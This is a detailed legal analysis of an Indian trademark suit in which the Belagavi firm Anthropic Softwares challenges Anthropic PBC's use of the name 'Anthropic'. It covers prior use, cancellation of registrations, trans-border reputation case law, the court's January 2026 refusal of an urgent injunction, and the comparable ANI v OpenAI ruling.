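The plaintiff needs evidence that customers saw the name "Anthropic" used with its products. This could be difficult because the products have their own names, which uday lists as Dopanet (the Wi-Fi platform), QuickTune (the driving-safety app) and TrueGuide (the education software). If a college knew the software only as TrueGuide and saw "Anthropic Softwares Private Limited" in small print on an invoice, a judge might doubt that "Anthropic" had much to do with the purchase. A login page or brochure that said "TrueGuide by Anthropic" would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic PBC could face a milder form of the same question, since it sells its models as Claude.

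Mulla, the founder, answers part of this objection in LatestLY's *Karnataka startup files complaint against Anthropic San Francisco for alleged brand violation*. He says that "our mark is Anthropic" and that the company uses it on social media and on its Play Store account. A developer name on an app store appears next to the product, so the store's dated records could connect the name to the product. A social media handle is weaker evidence, since anyone can create one without having anything to sell.

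The plaintiff doesn't have to prove a sale in every month. According to Chambers, the Supreme Court has held that use of a mark isn't limited to putting it on goods or selling them, so advertising a product or preparing its launch can sometimes count. In *Uniply Industries v Unicorn Plywood* (2001), the Court also observed that small early sales may be enough to establish priority, taking into account whether use continued and how well the public knew the mark. This helps a company with very little share capital. But the section 34 defense requires continued use, so it isn't available to a business that sold a few licenses in 2018 and then stopped for three years.

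An applicant who claims to have used a mark before applying must file an affidavit with supporting documents, which the Indian intellectual property office's online procedural guide sorts into primary and secondary. The Belagavi company should therefore have committed itself in October 2025 to a date of first use and to documents supporting it. If it gave the court a different date, Anthropic PBC's lawyers would emphasize the discrepancy.

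A claim of earlier use can be challenged for lack of evidence, as happened in a case over the mark MOLTY. According to the judgment on Indian Kanoon, an online library of Indian case law, a company from Jammu and Kashmir claimed to have adopted the mark on 1 April 1995 and used it ever since. The company was incorporated on 25 April 1995. The objection was that it had produced no documents showing that use.

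The Belagavi company's public account of the years before 2021 so far consists mostly of its incorporation, the two startup programs, a patent that Mulla dates to 2018, and statements about building products. Several years of development is normal for a software company, but it doesn't create customers. A dated contract with a school from 2018 or 2019, renewed each year since, would help the plaintiff more than all of these together.

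### The attempt to cancel Anthropic PBC's registrations

Thyagarajan reports that Anthropic Softwares has asked for Anthropic PBC's registrations to be cancelled. It alleges bad faith and argues that the registrations would confuse consumers in the IT services sector. Anthropic Softwares apparently missed its chance to object when the registry advertised the marks. Mulla has said that the company never expected a foreign firm to register the name.

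Under section 57, anyone with a real interest can ask the Registrar or a High Court to cancel or change an entry that should not be on the register. The trial court in Belagavi can't cancel or change an entry. Registration is prima facie evidence that a mark is valid, so the challenger has to prove its case.

Bad faith will be hard to prove on the public facts. Anthropic PBC's founders chose the name in San Francisco, and nothing reported suggests that they had heard of the Belagavi company. The word "anthropic" means "relating to human beings", which gives an AI company an obvious innocent reason to choose it. The plaintiff would do better with evidence that Anthropic PBC's lawyers found the Belagavi company in a search and registered the name in India anyway. A search of company names or Indian domains might well have turned it up. Even then, the lawyers might have honestly but wrongly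 concluded that an obscure company had no trademark rights.

Prior use is a more promising ground than bad faith, because the Act bars registration of a mark if the law of passing off could prevent its use. Courts sometimes treat the two grounds together. In the Bombay High Court's *Rajat Kumar Versus Shivankar Gupta & Anr* (2026), Justice Arif Doctor cancelled a registration of TRACTORJUNCTION for bad faith after the petitioner proved prior use. However, the owner in that case never appeared to defend the registration, and Anthropic PBC can afford to defend its own.

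A court can narrow a registration instead of cancelling it, by removing some of the goods or services it covers. A petitioner before the Delhi High Court (2025) asked for this in class 42, arguing that the owner of a broad registration had never genuinely intended to offer some of the services. If the Belagavi company proves that it used the name first for school software but not for AI models, removing school software from Anthropic PBC's registrations would fit the evidence better than cancelling them.

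### When a cancellation case stops the suit

Section 124 sets out when a judge must halt an infringement suit to wait for a cancellation case. It applies only if the defendant pleads that the plaintiff's registration is invalid, or if the defendant relies on its own registration under section 30(2)(e) and the plaintiff pleads that this registration is invalid.

If a case to cancel the registration is already pending, the judge must stay the suit until that case ends. If none is pending, the judge decides whether the challenge to the registration is at least arguable. If it is, the judge adjourns the suit for three months so the challenger can apply to the High Court for cancellation, and an application within that time stays the suit. A challenger who doesn't apply in time loses the challenge, and the suit continues without it. The Supreme Court held in *Patel Field Marshal v P.M. Diesels*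 (2017) that the challenger can't revive it later through a separate cancellation case.

Getting a registration could slow the plaintiff's suit. Section 124 doesn't apply to a suit for passing off alone, because that isn't an infringement suit. But if the plaintiff got its registration and added an infringement claim, Anthropic PBC would rely on its own registrations, and the plaintiff would have to argue that they were invalid. Because the plaintiff has already filed a case to cancel them, the judge would then have to stay the infringement claim.

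The delay might be long. In the Bombay case, the court took from 2022 to March 2026 to decide a petition that nobody opposed. Verdictum, a legal news site, published an order from a dispute between rice sellers over a picture of the deity Ayyappa. One side sued for infringement in 2012 in Bellary, another district of Karnataka. The other asked for cancellation in 2016, and that case was still pending in 2023.

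During a stay, the judge can still protect the plaintiff with interim orders, including an injunction. The passing-off claim could also go ahead separately in principle, but a judge might be reluctant to hear evidence about who used the name first while the Registrar or a High Court was deciding nearly the same question.

So adding an infringement claim now would probably be a mistake, unless the plaintiff needs one to keep the case in Belagavi. Adding it after winning the cancellation case would make more sense. If the plaintiff had registrations and Anthropic PBC had lost its own, section 30(2)(e) would no longer protect Anthropic PBC, and the infringement claim would become the stronger of the two.

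### A worked example with the dates 2017, 2021 and 2026

Suppose a local company starts in 2017. A foreign company registers the same name in India in 2021, starts selling there in 2023, and opens an office in 2026. The local company then sues. Of the registration dates reported in the real dispute, 2021 is the least favorable to the local company.

**The local company proves continuous use since 2017.** It has contracts with schools for every year. Its use began before both the registration and the foreign company's first sale, so section 34 protects its school software from an infringement claim. It can also sue for passing off, and the foreign company's registration is no defense. To win that claim, it still has to show that the foreign company's use is likely to mislead the local company's customers, which will be easier for an AI tutor than for a coding assistant. The local company has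 the better right to the name for school software, and a good case for cancelling or narrowing the registration.

**The local company's use was sporadic.** It sold one license in 2018, released an app in 2019, and then did almost nothing until regular sales began in 2022. On these facts, its continuous use starts after the registration, so section 34 doesn't apply. The foreign company could counterclaim for infringement, and the local company might have to give up its own name. The local company might still argue that the 2018 and 2019 customers remembered it, or rely on *Neon* because the foreign company sold nothing until 2023, but the local company's position is much weaker.

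If the local company can prove regular sales only from 2022, the missing filing date could decide the case. The local company would have its defense if the foreign company's registration dates from June 2023 instead of 2021, and if the foreign company had made no earlier use of the name that counts in India. If the local company can prove continuous use since 2017, it doesn't matter which date is right.

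**Both sides hold registrations.** The local company applied in October 2025 and later got its registration. While both registrations stand, neither side can succeed against the other for infringement. The local company can still win on passing off, as Bai did, if it proves continuous use since 2017. If its use was sporadic, it probably can't stop the foreign company, but its registration protects it from the infringement counterclaim. To win, the foreign company would have to get that registration cancelled or prove passing off itself.

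The two might then share the name. Section 12 of the Act allows the Registrar to register the same mark for more than one owner if each has used it honestly. *A Brief History of Honest Concurrent Use in India's Trademark Law* (Vyas and Gour, 2025) also considers whether honest concurrent use can be a defense in its own right. For a company that isn't sure it can prove its early sales, the possibility of shared registration may be the best reason to have applied for a trademark, even eight years late.

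## Can a reputation built abroad defeat a small earlier user?

A foreign company whose name is famous abroad can sometimes stop an Indian business from using that name, even if the foreign company has never sold anything in India. It has to show trans-border reputation, meaning that customers in India already knew the name as its own. The doctrine probably won't help Anthropic PBC much, because the Belagavi company took the name in 2017 and Anthropic PBC didn't exist until 2021. Anthropic PBC could benefit only if the Belagavi company's early trade was so small, or had such long gaps, that the name attracted no customers until Anthropic PBC was already known in India.

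There is no report that Anthropic PBC has argued trans-border reputation, and Ghosh doesn't mention it when summarizing the company's defense. For now, any such argument is an inference from the case law.

### The leading cases

In the main disputes between foreign and Indian companies, the courts examined what each side had done by a certain date. Only the Supreme Court's rulings bind the court in Belagavi.

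| Case | Foreign company | Indian company | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool (Supreme Court, 1996) | Used the name from 1937; its Indian registration lapsed in 1977 | Applied to register it in 1986 | Foreign |
| Milmet v Allergan (Supreme Court, 2004) | Used the name abroad from September 1992 | Got approval to sell its drug in August 1993 | Foreign |
| Toyota v Prius (Supreme Court, 2017) | Launched in Japan in 1997 and in India in 2010 | Used the name from April 2001 | Indian |
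| Bolt v Ujoy (Delhi High Court, 2023) | Used the name abroad from 2018 | Announced its product in October 2020 | Indian |
| Whistler (Delhi High Court, 2026) | Registered the name in Britain in 2005; tried to enter India in 2025 | Registered it in 2008 and sold from 2018 | Indian |
| Alphard (Delhi High Court, 2026) | Launched abroad in 2002; private buyers brought the product to India | Registered the name in 2015 | Foreign |

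In *N.R. Dongre v Whirlpool*, the American appliance maker had sold very few machines in India, some of them to the US embassy, but it had advertised in foreign magazines that circulated there. The Supreme Court left in place an interim injunction against an Indian group that was putting the name on washing machines. Later judges took the case to mean that advertising a name widely in India can count as using it there. But the Indian group had hardly traded under the name and had no convincing explanation for choosing it. The Belagavi company may also turn out to have had few early sales, but it can't have copied its name from the American Anthropic, which didn't yet exist.

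*Milmet* was even more favourable to foreign companies. Allergan and an Indian company both sold eye medicines called OCUFLOX, and the Supreme Court held that Allergan's lack of Indian sales was irrelevant if it had been first in the world market. It reasoned that doctors follow medical developments abroad and that confusing two medicines can be dangerous. The Court also warned against letting multinationals with no plans to enter India "throttle" an Indian company that had honestly adopted a name and reached the market first. *Balancing Territoriality and Transborder Reputation in India* (Anand and Somanath, 2025) reads the judgment as requiring a reputation in India, which is a better description of the present law than of *Milmet*. Even the world-market test wouldn't help Anthropic PBC if the Belagavi company was trading before 2021.

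*Neon Laboratories*, a drug-name dispute that the Supreme Court decided in October 2015, involved no foreign company, but the Court cited *Whirlpool* and *Milmet* for the "first in the market" test. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Trademarks* (2015) describes this test, under which the earlier trader generally prevails. If the Belagavi company took the name in 2017 but sold nothing until 2023, it could have a problem like Neon's.

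### The shift to proof of goodwill in India

The law became harder for foreign companies in 2017, when the Supreme Court ruled on Toyota's attempt to stop an Indian maker of car accessories from using the name Prius. In *Toyota Jidosha Kabushiki Kaisha v. M/S Prius Auto Industries Ltd*, Justice Gogoi (2017) rejected the "universality" doctrine, under which a trademark identifies the same source everywhere, and adopted the "territoriality" principle, under which a company has to build goodwill in a name separately in each country.

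Toyota had to prove that the Prius had substantial goodwill in India by April 2001, when an Indian company began using the name. Its evidence included magazine coverage, online encyclopedia entries and two short items in the Economic Times from 1997. The Court found this insufficient, partly because people in India had little exposure to the internet in 2001. Toyota's fame as a carmaker did not help, because the claim was about the name Prius.

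Under the ruling, a foreign company could show its presence in India "in a more subtle form", without an office or even what the Court called "a real market" there. As one example, the Court cited a 1901 English case in which a French carmaker that had chosen not to sell in England still won because individuals had imported its cars.

The Estonian company Bolt, which runs ride-hailing and scooter services, failed this test in 2023. It objected to the Indian company Ujoy using the name for electric vehicle chargers. *Bolt Technology Ou vs Ujoy Technology Private Limited & Anr* (Justice Varma, 2023) records Bolt's claims that people in India had downloaded its app at least 200,000 times and that its advertising there had reached more than three million customers. But Bolt offered no services in India. According to Verdictum, the appeal judges accepted that Bolt had shown "limited knowledge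 and awareness" of its app, but not a substantial spillover of reputation. They upheld the refusal of an interim injunction.

The Whistler dispute, between an Irish whiskey producer and the Indian distiller Piccadily, is the closest of the recent cases to the Belagavi one, because a foreign company arrived late and found a local business already selling under the name. *When Reputation Travels but Goods Do Not* (Nanda, 2026) explains that the Delhi court declined to apply *Milmet*'s world-market test and wanted to know who had visited the Irish company's websites and how often. The court also disregarded social media statistics that didn't show views or engagement. However, Piccadily could prove years of sales, which the Belagavi company has yet to do in public.

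On 4 May 2026, Toyota won its case to cancel an Indian company's registration of the name Alphard, although it had never launched or advertised this luxury vehicle in India. Wolters Kluwer's *Digital Footprints, Analog Goodwill* lists evidence the judges accepted, including resale listings from 2007 and 2008, threads on an Indian car forum, and records of private imports. The judges asked whether a significant part of the relevant group of Indian consumers, which they took to be buyers of luxury vehicles, recognized the name.

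SpicyIP's *Beyond Prius?* (2026) argues that this test blurs the difference between reputation, which only requires people to know a name, and goodwill, which requires some business or market in the country. That seems right, although *Prius* was also unclear on the point. The Alphard case is also a poor guide to disputes with an earlier user, because the Indian company had applied to register the name as one it proposed to use, and Toyota's evidence went back to years before that application.

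### When did Anthropic PBC become known in India?

The foreign companies in these cases were all trying to stop an Indian rival or cancel its registration. Anthropic PBC is the defendant, so it may not need the doctrine of trans-border reputation at all. If the Belagavi company can't prove goodwill of its own, its passing-off claim fails even if nobody in India had heard of Anthropic PBC. Anthropic PBC would need the doctrine mainly to show that it had the earlier right, for example in a counterclaim.

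The plaintiff normally has to show that it already had goodwill when the defendant began the disputed conduct. Mulla, the plaintiff's founder, dates Anthropic PBC's entry into India to December 2025, but a court may well choose an earlier date. In *Prius*, the Supreme Court quoted a British judgment saying that a business with customers in a country can have goodwill there without an office. Anthropic PBC opened its Claude.ai website to about 95 countries in October 2023, apparently including India. So the Belagavi company should plan to prove that it had goodwill by 2023, not just by the time the Bengaluru office opened.

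If the plaintiff had regular customers before 2021, there was no foreign reputation to compete with. If its first regular customers came in 2021 or 2022, Anthropic PBC already existed but had no product on general sale. Some Indian AI researchers would have known the company's name from its papers, and its lawyers could cite Alphard to argue that a small, specialized audience is enough to establish a reputation. But the plaintiff says it sells to schools and colleges, and probably few school administrators in Karnataka had heard of Anthropic PBC in 2022.

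The doctrine seriously threatens the plaintiff only if the plaintiff's goodwill began in 2023 or later. Anthropic PBC could then produce monthly records of Indian accounts and payments, which are much better evidence than download totals or press cuttings. Developers in India who signed up before the company had an office there would resemble the people who imported the Alphard. Internet evidence, which failed to prove a reputation in 2001, should also carry more weight for 2023, when far more people in India were online.

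Anthropic PBC would still have to show that these customers knew the name Anthropic. Many people use Claude without thinking about who makes it, and after *Prius* a court shouldn't assume that a product's fame extends to every name its maker uses. Developers are easier to count as knowing the name, because they open accounts with Anthropic and receive its bills.

Anthropic PBC's later success in India doesn't show that it had goodwill there in 2022. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, puts India at 5.8% of the company's customer base as of 2025, which is good evidence of goodwill in that year. The appeal judges in *Prius* rejected the trial judge's findings partly because those findings rested on evidence from after April 2001.

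### How much local trade is enough?

Indian law sets no minimum number of customers or sales to establish prior use. In *Uniply Industries v Unicorn Plywood* (2001), two plywood companies each claimed to have used similar names first. The Supreme Court observed that small experimental sales, test marketing and even promotional gifts may be enough if they are genuine and the use continues. It added that other courts had dismissed some early sales as too small to matter. The Court didn't decide which company came first, and sent the dispute to trial without granting either side an interim injunction.

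In *Satyam Infoway v Sifynet* (2004), a dispute over "Sify" domain names, the court also held that a short period of using a name can be enough, depending on how much the business sold and advertised. But Satyam had about half a million subscribers, so the case is weak support for a company with a handful of customers.

The Court also held that a domain name can identify a business as a trademark does, and that the law of passing off protects domain names used this way. The Belagavi company could therefore rely on anthropic.in as well as its trading name if customers used the site to find or buy its products, though owning the address would prove little by itself. Since an Indian court wanted visitor data for an Irish whiskey website, a court could reasonably ask the plaintiff for the same data on anthropic.in.

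English courts have protected quite small businesses. In *Sutherland v V2 Music* (2002), a little-known funk band called Liberty sued a pop group that had taken the same name after a television talent show made its members famous. The High Court found that the funk band's goodwill was small but not trivial and ruled for it, and the pop group became Liberty X. By that standard, a dozen schools that had paid for the software every year since 2019 would probably be enough to establish goodwill, while one free trial at a college would not.

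A gap in trading is less damaging in a passing-off claim than under section 34, the defense for earlier users that requires continuous use. Goodwill can outlast the business for a while if people still remember the name. In *Ad-Lib Club v Granville* (1971), the owner of a London nightclub obtained an injunction about five years after the club had closed. But the club had been famous, and fewer people would remember a software company that served two or three colleges in 2018 and then stopped trading for a time.

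According to Pratap, the Belagavi company pleads that it has "significant goodwill" across the Indian subcontinent. That claim is broader than it needs and much harder to prove than steady trade with schools in Karnataka. A narrower claim would also make it easier to identify which customers Anthropic PBC is likely to mislead.

### Are the products and customers different enough?

Anthropic PBC's best argument may be that the companies do different things. An engineer choosing a coding assistant or a principal choosing admissions software is unlikely to be comparing these two companies. No report says Anthropic PBC has pleaded this, though it would fit its reported denial that the plaintiff has demonstrated confusion.

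*Bolt* gives this argument some support. According to LiveLaw, the court found that Bolt had no trans-border reputation in charging services, noting that it had only installed chargers for its own vehicles in a handful of places. If a reputation for scooter rental doesn't extend to charging electric vehicles, goodwill in school software shouldn't automatically extend to AI models.

But by the same reasoning, Anthropic PBC's reputation for AI models wouldn't give it a better claim than the plaintiff to the name for school administration software. Applied to both sides, *Bolt* suggests that each company would keep the name in its own field. That is less than the plaintiff wants, but it would protect the business the plaintiff says it has.

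Very well-known businesses can get wider protection. In *Mahendra & Mahendra Paper Mills v Mahindra & Mahindra* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld an interim injunction for a large industrial group even though the other company sold different goods. The group had used its name for decades, and people across India associated the name with a wide range of businesses. Anthropic Softwares has shown nothing comparable, so its protection is probably limited to its own products and similar ones.

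The argument that the two companies sell different products is weakest in education. Anthropic PBC said in February 2026 that Pratham, the education charity, planned to expand its Claude-powered testing tool from 20 schools to 100 by the end of the year. If the Belagavi company was already selling to schools, Anthropic PBC has moved toward its market, and each new school weakens the argument further. Anthropic PBC could answer that Pratham's tool has its own name, the Anytime Testing Machine, and that teachers may never see the word Anthropic.

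Customers can also confuse two products that sell at different prices. In the Whistler case, the Irish and Indian whiskeys sold at different prices, but the court still found confusion likely because shoppers ask for whiskey by name at a counter. A headteacher who searches for "Anthropic" on a colleague's recommendation relies on the name in much the same way.

### The plaintiff's best answer

The company pleads that it has used the name since 2017, and Mulla told NDTV, in remarks that NE Herald carried, that existing and new customers know it as Anthropic. The legal argument that best fits these claims is that *Prius* protects a local business against a foreign company that became known in India later. No report quotes the plaintiff as relying on *Prius*, but its lawyers will almost certainly cite it.

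In *Prius*, the Supreme Court quoted the legal scholar Christopher Wadlow's warning that a tiny local business might block an international company, and might even exist for that purpose. Anthropic PBC could use the passage to argue that a company with few customers shouldn't control a name that millions of people now associate with someone else. But the Belagavi company can't have chosen its name in 2017 to block a company founded four years later. In the same passage, Wadlow also warns against exposing honest local traders to lawsuits from foreign companies they have barely heard of.

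The Belagavi company may have more trouble explaining why it waited. The Supreme Court criticized Toyota for its unexplained delay. The appeal judges had found that Toyota knew about the Indian company's use of Prius by April 2003, but Toyota didn't sue until December 2009. Anthropic PBC could argue that the Belagavi company watched Claude grow from 2023 and went to court only in 2026. Mulla's account that confusion began to increase in mid-2025 is a reasonable answer, and the delay is much shorter than Toyota's. An email from 2023 complaining about the American company would make that answer less convincing, but it would also help show that the Belagavi company was in business by then.

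## Why did the court decline to stop Anthropic PBC at the outset?

In January 2026 the Belagavi court refused to restrain Anthropic PBC without hearing it first, because the plaintiff hadn't shown a threat so immediate that an order couldn't wait for a hearing. The judge didn't decide who has the better right to the name. The plaintiff's application for an interim injunction remained pending, and by late October no outlet had reported a decision on it.

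The order covers two interlocutory applications, which are requests made within a suit. Nayak (2026), in *Orders on IA No.I and II*, first considered whether the plaintiff could sue without trying mediation, and then whether to grant the temporary injunction. The order is dated 17 January, so TechCrunch's date of 20 January, which much of the coverage repeats, is wrong unless it refers to the day the summons went out.

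### Permission to sue without mediation

Since 2018, section 12A of the Commercial Courts Act has required plaintiffs in commercial disputes to attempt mediation before they sue, unless the suit "contemplates" urgent interim relief. Mediation can take three months, or five if both sides agree to extend it. In *Patil Automation v Rakheja Engineers* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the rule is mandatory and that courts must reject a plaint filed in breach of it.

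Judge Nayak reasoned that the plaintiff could skip mediation because it had applied for an urgent injunction. The application isn't enough by itself, since any plaintiff can attach one to a suit. In *Yamini Manohar v T.K.D. Keerthi*, the Supreme Court of India (2023) held that plaintiffs can't avoid mediation merely by asking for urgent relief, and that judges should check whether the request is a disguise for avoiding it (LiveLaw, *Commercial Courts Should Examine If Plea For Urgent Interim Relief*, 2023). The plaint, the documents and the facts have to show a need for urgent relief (SCC Online, *Pre-Institution Mediation*). But the Court called this check a "precise and limited exercise", and it let the suit before it go ahead.

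In October 2025, less than three months before the Belagavi order, the Supreme Court made the check easier to pass in intellectual property cases. *Novenco Building and Industry A/S v. Xero Energy Engineering Solutions Private Ltd* (Aradhe, 2025) concerned a Danish maker of industrial fans that accused its former Indian distributor and a related company of selling copies. Novenco discovered the competing products in July 2022 and sent a cease-and-desist notice that December, but didn't sue until June 2024. The Himachal Pradesh High Court rejected the plaint, partly because it took the delay as a sign that the matter wasn't urgent.

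The Supreme Court restored the suit, reasoning that each new sale of an infringing product causes new harm, so a case can be urgent even if the infringement began years ago. Under *Novenco*, the judge asks whether the relief is plausibly urgent from the plaintiff's standpoint, not whether the plaintiff deserves it. Signs of urgency include immediate danger and the risk that a later order would come too late to help.

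By that standard Nayak was probably right to waive mediation, even though the stated reason was thin. The plaint alleged that customers were already confused, and the plaintiff had filed an announcement that Anthropic PBC would soon open in Bengaluru. *Novenco* concerned patents and designs, but Justice Aradhe relied partly on the public interest in preventing consumer confusion, which is at least as strong a reason in a trademark case. Other judges have been just as brief. The Delhi High Court exempted one plaintiff from mediation in a single paragraph, citing mass consumer deception and the injunction application filed with the suit.

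Nayak kept all of Anthropic PBC's objections open, so the company can still argue that the plaintiff should have tried mediation before suing. The Karnataka High Court (2023) records that a commercial court in the state accepted that argument in July 2022 and returned the plaint in a suit over the names Prestige and Prestige Estates, although that plaintiff had also applied for an injunction. But that decision came before *Yamini Manohar* and *Novenco*, and Anthropic PBC would gain little except time by winning the point. The plaintiff could go through mediation and sue again, and could then complain about the company's open Bengaluru office.

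### Why the judge saw no imminent threat

An ex parte injunction binds someone who has had no chance to answer. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge must therefore notify the other side first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the injunction. Legal Era's *Belagavi Court Denies Urgent Restraint on Anthropic PBC* attributes a similar observation to Nayak, but in the order, the judge wrote only that an injunction without notice requires an "imminent threat of infringement or violation".

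The plaintiff produced the October 2025 newspaper article about Anthropic PBC's first Indian office and a copy of the company's web announcement to show such a threat. The judge noted that the plaint gave the company's address as San Francisco and inferred that it had not yet set up in India. The plaintiff's lawyer cited earlier decisions, but Nayak found them no help at this stage because the courts in those cases had already heard the defendant.

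The judge was right that Anthropic PBC had no office in India yet. But a foreign address is weak evidence that a company isn't doing business in India, because it can sell software there from San Francisco.

The plaintiff's own exhibit probably showed that Anthropic PBC was already using the name in India. The order's description of the exhibit matches the October announcement, in which Anthropic said that India ranked second in consumer use of Claude and that Claude already supported major Indian languages. If the plaintiff filed the whole page, the judge had evidence of current use, but nothing in the order suggests that anyone pointed it out. The plaintiff had mainly argued that it feared the company's upcoming entry into India.

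A complaint about a service already on sale would have been stronger, but it might not have led to an injunction without notice either. Claude had been available in India for about two years, so a judge could reasonably ask why one more month would matter.

The judge ruled that the suit was urgent enough to skip mediation but that there was no imminent threat. The lengths of the two waits explain the difference. Mediation begun on the date of the order could have lasted until mid-April, or mid-June with an extension, which was after the planned opening. Hearing Anthropic PBC first was supposed to take only 30 days, because the judge set the next date for 16 February, and a company that cannot wait five months may still be able to wait one. But nobody appeared for Anthropic PBC on 16 February, and the wait became much longer.

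| Decision | What the judge asks | Result in Belagavi |
|---|---|---|
| Waiving mediation | Could the plaintiff plausibly need protection before mediation ends? | Waived, with the defendant's objections kept open |
| Injunction without notice | Would serious harm come before the court can hear the defendant? | Refused on 17 January 2026 |
| Interim injunction after hearing both sides | Does the plaintiff have a good enough case, and who would suffer more while it is pending? | No reported decision by late October 2026 |

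Some harm can't be prevented if a court waits a month. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court made orders to protect live cricket broadcasts from pirate streams. It reasoned that slow blocking would cause irreparable infringement, according to *IPR INSIGHTS AUG 2026* (2026), a law firm's digest. A company's name doesn't lose its value as quickly as the right to show a match live, which is worth almost nothing once the match is over.

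### What happened to the application?

The January refusal decided only whether Anthropic PBC had to stop before it could reply. Nayak wrote that the court had to hear the defendant before making any order on the injunction application, and issued an urgent notice of the application along with the summons. The judge made no finding about prior use, goodwill or confusion, so the refusal shouldn't count against the plaintiff later. The plaintiff can also rely again on the decisions that didn't help it in January, since they concern the later stage.

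Ghosh, writing on 23 October, didn't mention any decision on the application. The two sides had been arguing about whether the Belagavi court can hear the case and, as Patel reported in June, whether the Indian subsidiary should be part of it. A judge can grant temporary protection before deciding such questions, but may well prefer to settle jurisdiction first.

The court may have refused or postponed the application in an order that no journalist noticed. It is much less likely that the court granted the application, because an injunction against Anthropic PBC would have been international news.

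### How would the application fare now?

To get an interim injunction after the court has heard both sides, a plaintiff must show three things, which the Supreme Court set out in *Dalpat Kumar v Prahlad Singh* (1992). The first is a prima facie case, meaning a serious claim with a reasonable prospect of success. The second is that the balance of convenience favors the plaintiff, meaning that refusing the injunction would do more harm than granting it. The third is that without the injunction the plaintiff would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money couldn't adequately compensate for.

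The plaintiff's interim request, as the order describes it, seems narrower than the suit. It asks the court to stop Anthropic PBC from using the name to pass itself off as associated with the plaintiff, while the suit seeks to stop the company from operating in India under that name at all. Anthropic PBC could offer to post a notice on its website saying that the two companies are unconnected. The plaintiff would presumably answer that sharing the name implies a connection even with such a notice.

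The identical name helps the plaintiff's prima facie case, and the Registrar's acceptance of its trademark application helps a little. The plaintiff has not yet publicly shown that it had early customers, but a few dated contracts with schools would probably be enough at this stage.

In *Midas Hygiene v Sudhir Bhatia* (2004), the Supreme Court said that an injunction should normally follow when someone infringes a trademark, and that delay alone doesn't prevent it. Without a registration, the plaintiff can't use the first point to support an infringement claim. The point about delay is also of limited use, because Justice Aradhe, citing *Midas* in *Novenco*, wrote that delay doesn't protect a "dishonest user", and there is no public evidence that Anthropic PBC is one. So the plaintiff may still have to explain why it waited until January 2026, even though the delay probably doesn't matter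 for section 12A.

The plaintiff's position on the balance of convenience has probably worsened since January. In *Wander v Antox* (1990), the Supreme Court considered whether the defendant was already running the disputed business or had yet to start it. Stopping an existing business usually does more harm. In January, Anthropic PBC had not yet opened its office, which counted against an urgent order. Now that the office is open, any order would do more harm.

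Harm to others also matters, because an order that interrupted Claude would hurt users who have no part in the dispute. CRN Asia's *Anthropic opens India office as revenue doubles, enterprise adoption of Claude accelerates* reports that nearly half of Claude's use in India is for computer and mathematical tasks, including software that businesses run in production. At the Bengaluru opening, Anthropic described work with two health charities, one of which coaches millions of families. An order about the name needn't interrupt Claude, but Anthropic PBC might have to rebrand in India and then change back if it won at trial.

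The plaintiff can reply that Anthropic PBC took this risk knowingly. TechCrunch reported the suit a week before the office opened, and a judge may give less weight to money a defendant spends after learning of a claim. This argument applies to the office and the staff hired since, but not to the Indian customers Anthropic PBC already had in 2025.

Courts often treat losing control of a name as irreparable harm, because nobody can count the customers lost as a result. Plaintiffs routinely ask for damages and an injunction together, so it isn't a strong answer for Anthropic PBC to point out that the plaintiff has put a figure on its losses, one the American company could easily pay. The passage of time may hurt the plaintiff more. If it has traded through most of 2026 without protection, it will find it harder to argue that it can't wait until trial.

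An interim order to drop the name throughout India looks unlikely on the public evidence. An order limited to software for schools would be easier to justify, because the plaintiff's claim is strongest there and Anthropic PBC would lose less. The judge could also let Anthropic PBC keep using the name but require it to keep accounts of its Indian revenue in case it later has to pay. Under *Wander*, an appeal court would overturn the judge's decision only if the judge had acted arbitrarily or ignored settled principles, so the first decision may well stand until trial.

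### The Delhi court's refusal to restrain ChatGPT

In November 2024, the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court for using its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. That court considered an interim injunction but made no early order either. According to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, it saw no evident immediate harm because OpenAI had stopped its web crawlers from collecting ANI's content.

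The court then held 32 hearings, most of them with six outside groups taking part, three on each side. It ruled on the interim application on 24 July 2026, twenty months after ANI sued. By comparison, nine months without a reported decision in Belagavi isn't unusual.

In ANI's suit against OpenAI, Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports the judge's provisional view that training on the articles was fair dealing under the Copyright Act and so did not infringe. Bansal added that an injunction would hold back AI development in India and hurt millions of ChatGPT users there, many of whom don't pay for it. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material is infringement. The main suit continues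 and, according to CMS, includes a request to make OpenAI disable ChatGPT's access to ANI's published works.

The passage about users carries less weight in a trademark case, though Anthropic PBC's lawyers would have good reason to quote it. Bansal thought that requiring licences from many sources would make building a language model uneconomic, but Anthropic PBC could go on offering the same model in India under another corporate name. Users also have an interest in knowing whose product they are buying, which in *Novenco* counted in favor of the company seeking protection. Bansal had already found that OpenAI's training probably didn't infringe, so the injunction against OpenAI would very likely have failed even if it had harmed no users.

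The two courts also gave different weight to the defendant being abroad, although they were answering different questions. In Belagavi, the judge took Anthropic PBC's San Francisco address as a sign that it had not arrived in India. In Delhi, the court applied Indian copyright law to OpenAI even though its servers were abroad. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover*, explains that it did so because ANI's content was accessed from India.

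Both sides have challenged the July ruling. *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that the High Court issued notice on ANI's appeal on 15 September. This means the court called for a response, and doesn't suggest that ANI will win. On 21 November OpenAI contested the finding that Indian law applies to training on servers abroad, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) gave 5 December as the hearing date. The Belagavi court doesn't have to follow the Delhi decision, and the pending appeals give it another reason for caution.

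## Why did it take months to bring the US company into the case?

The Belagavi court's first summons went unanswered, its second went to the wrong company, and serving the US company by treaty is slow. The US company, Anthropic PBC, missed the hearing on 16 February and seems to have appeared only by August, after service through the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad. The press reported on its written statement, the formal answer to the suit, in October. Meanwhile, the plaintiff spent months trying to add the subsidiary, Anthropic India, to the suit.

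### The missed hearing of 16 February

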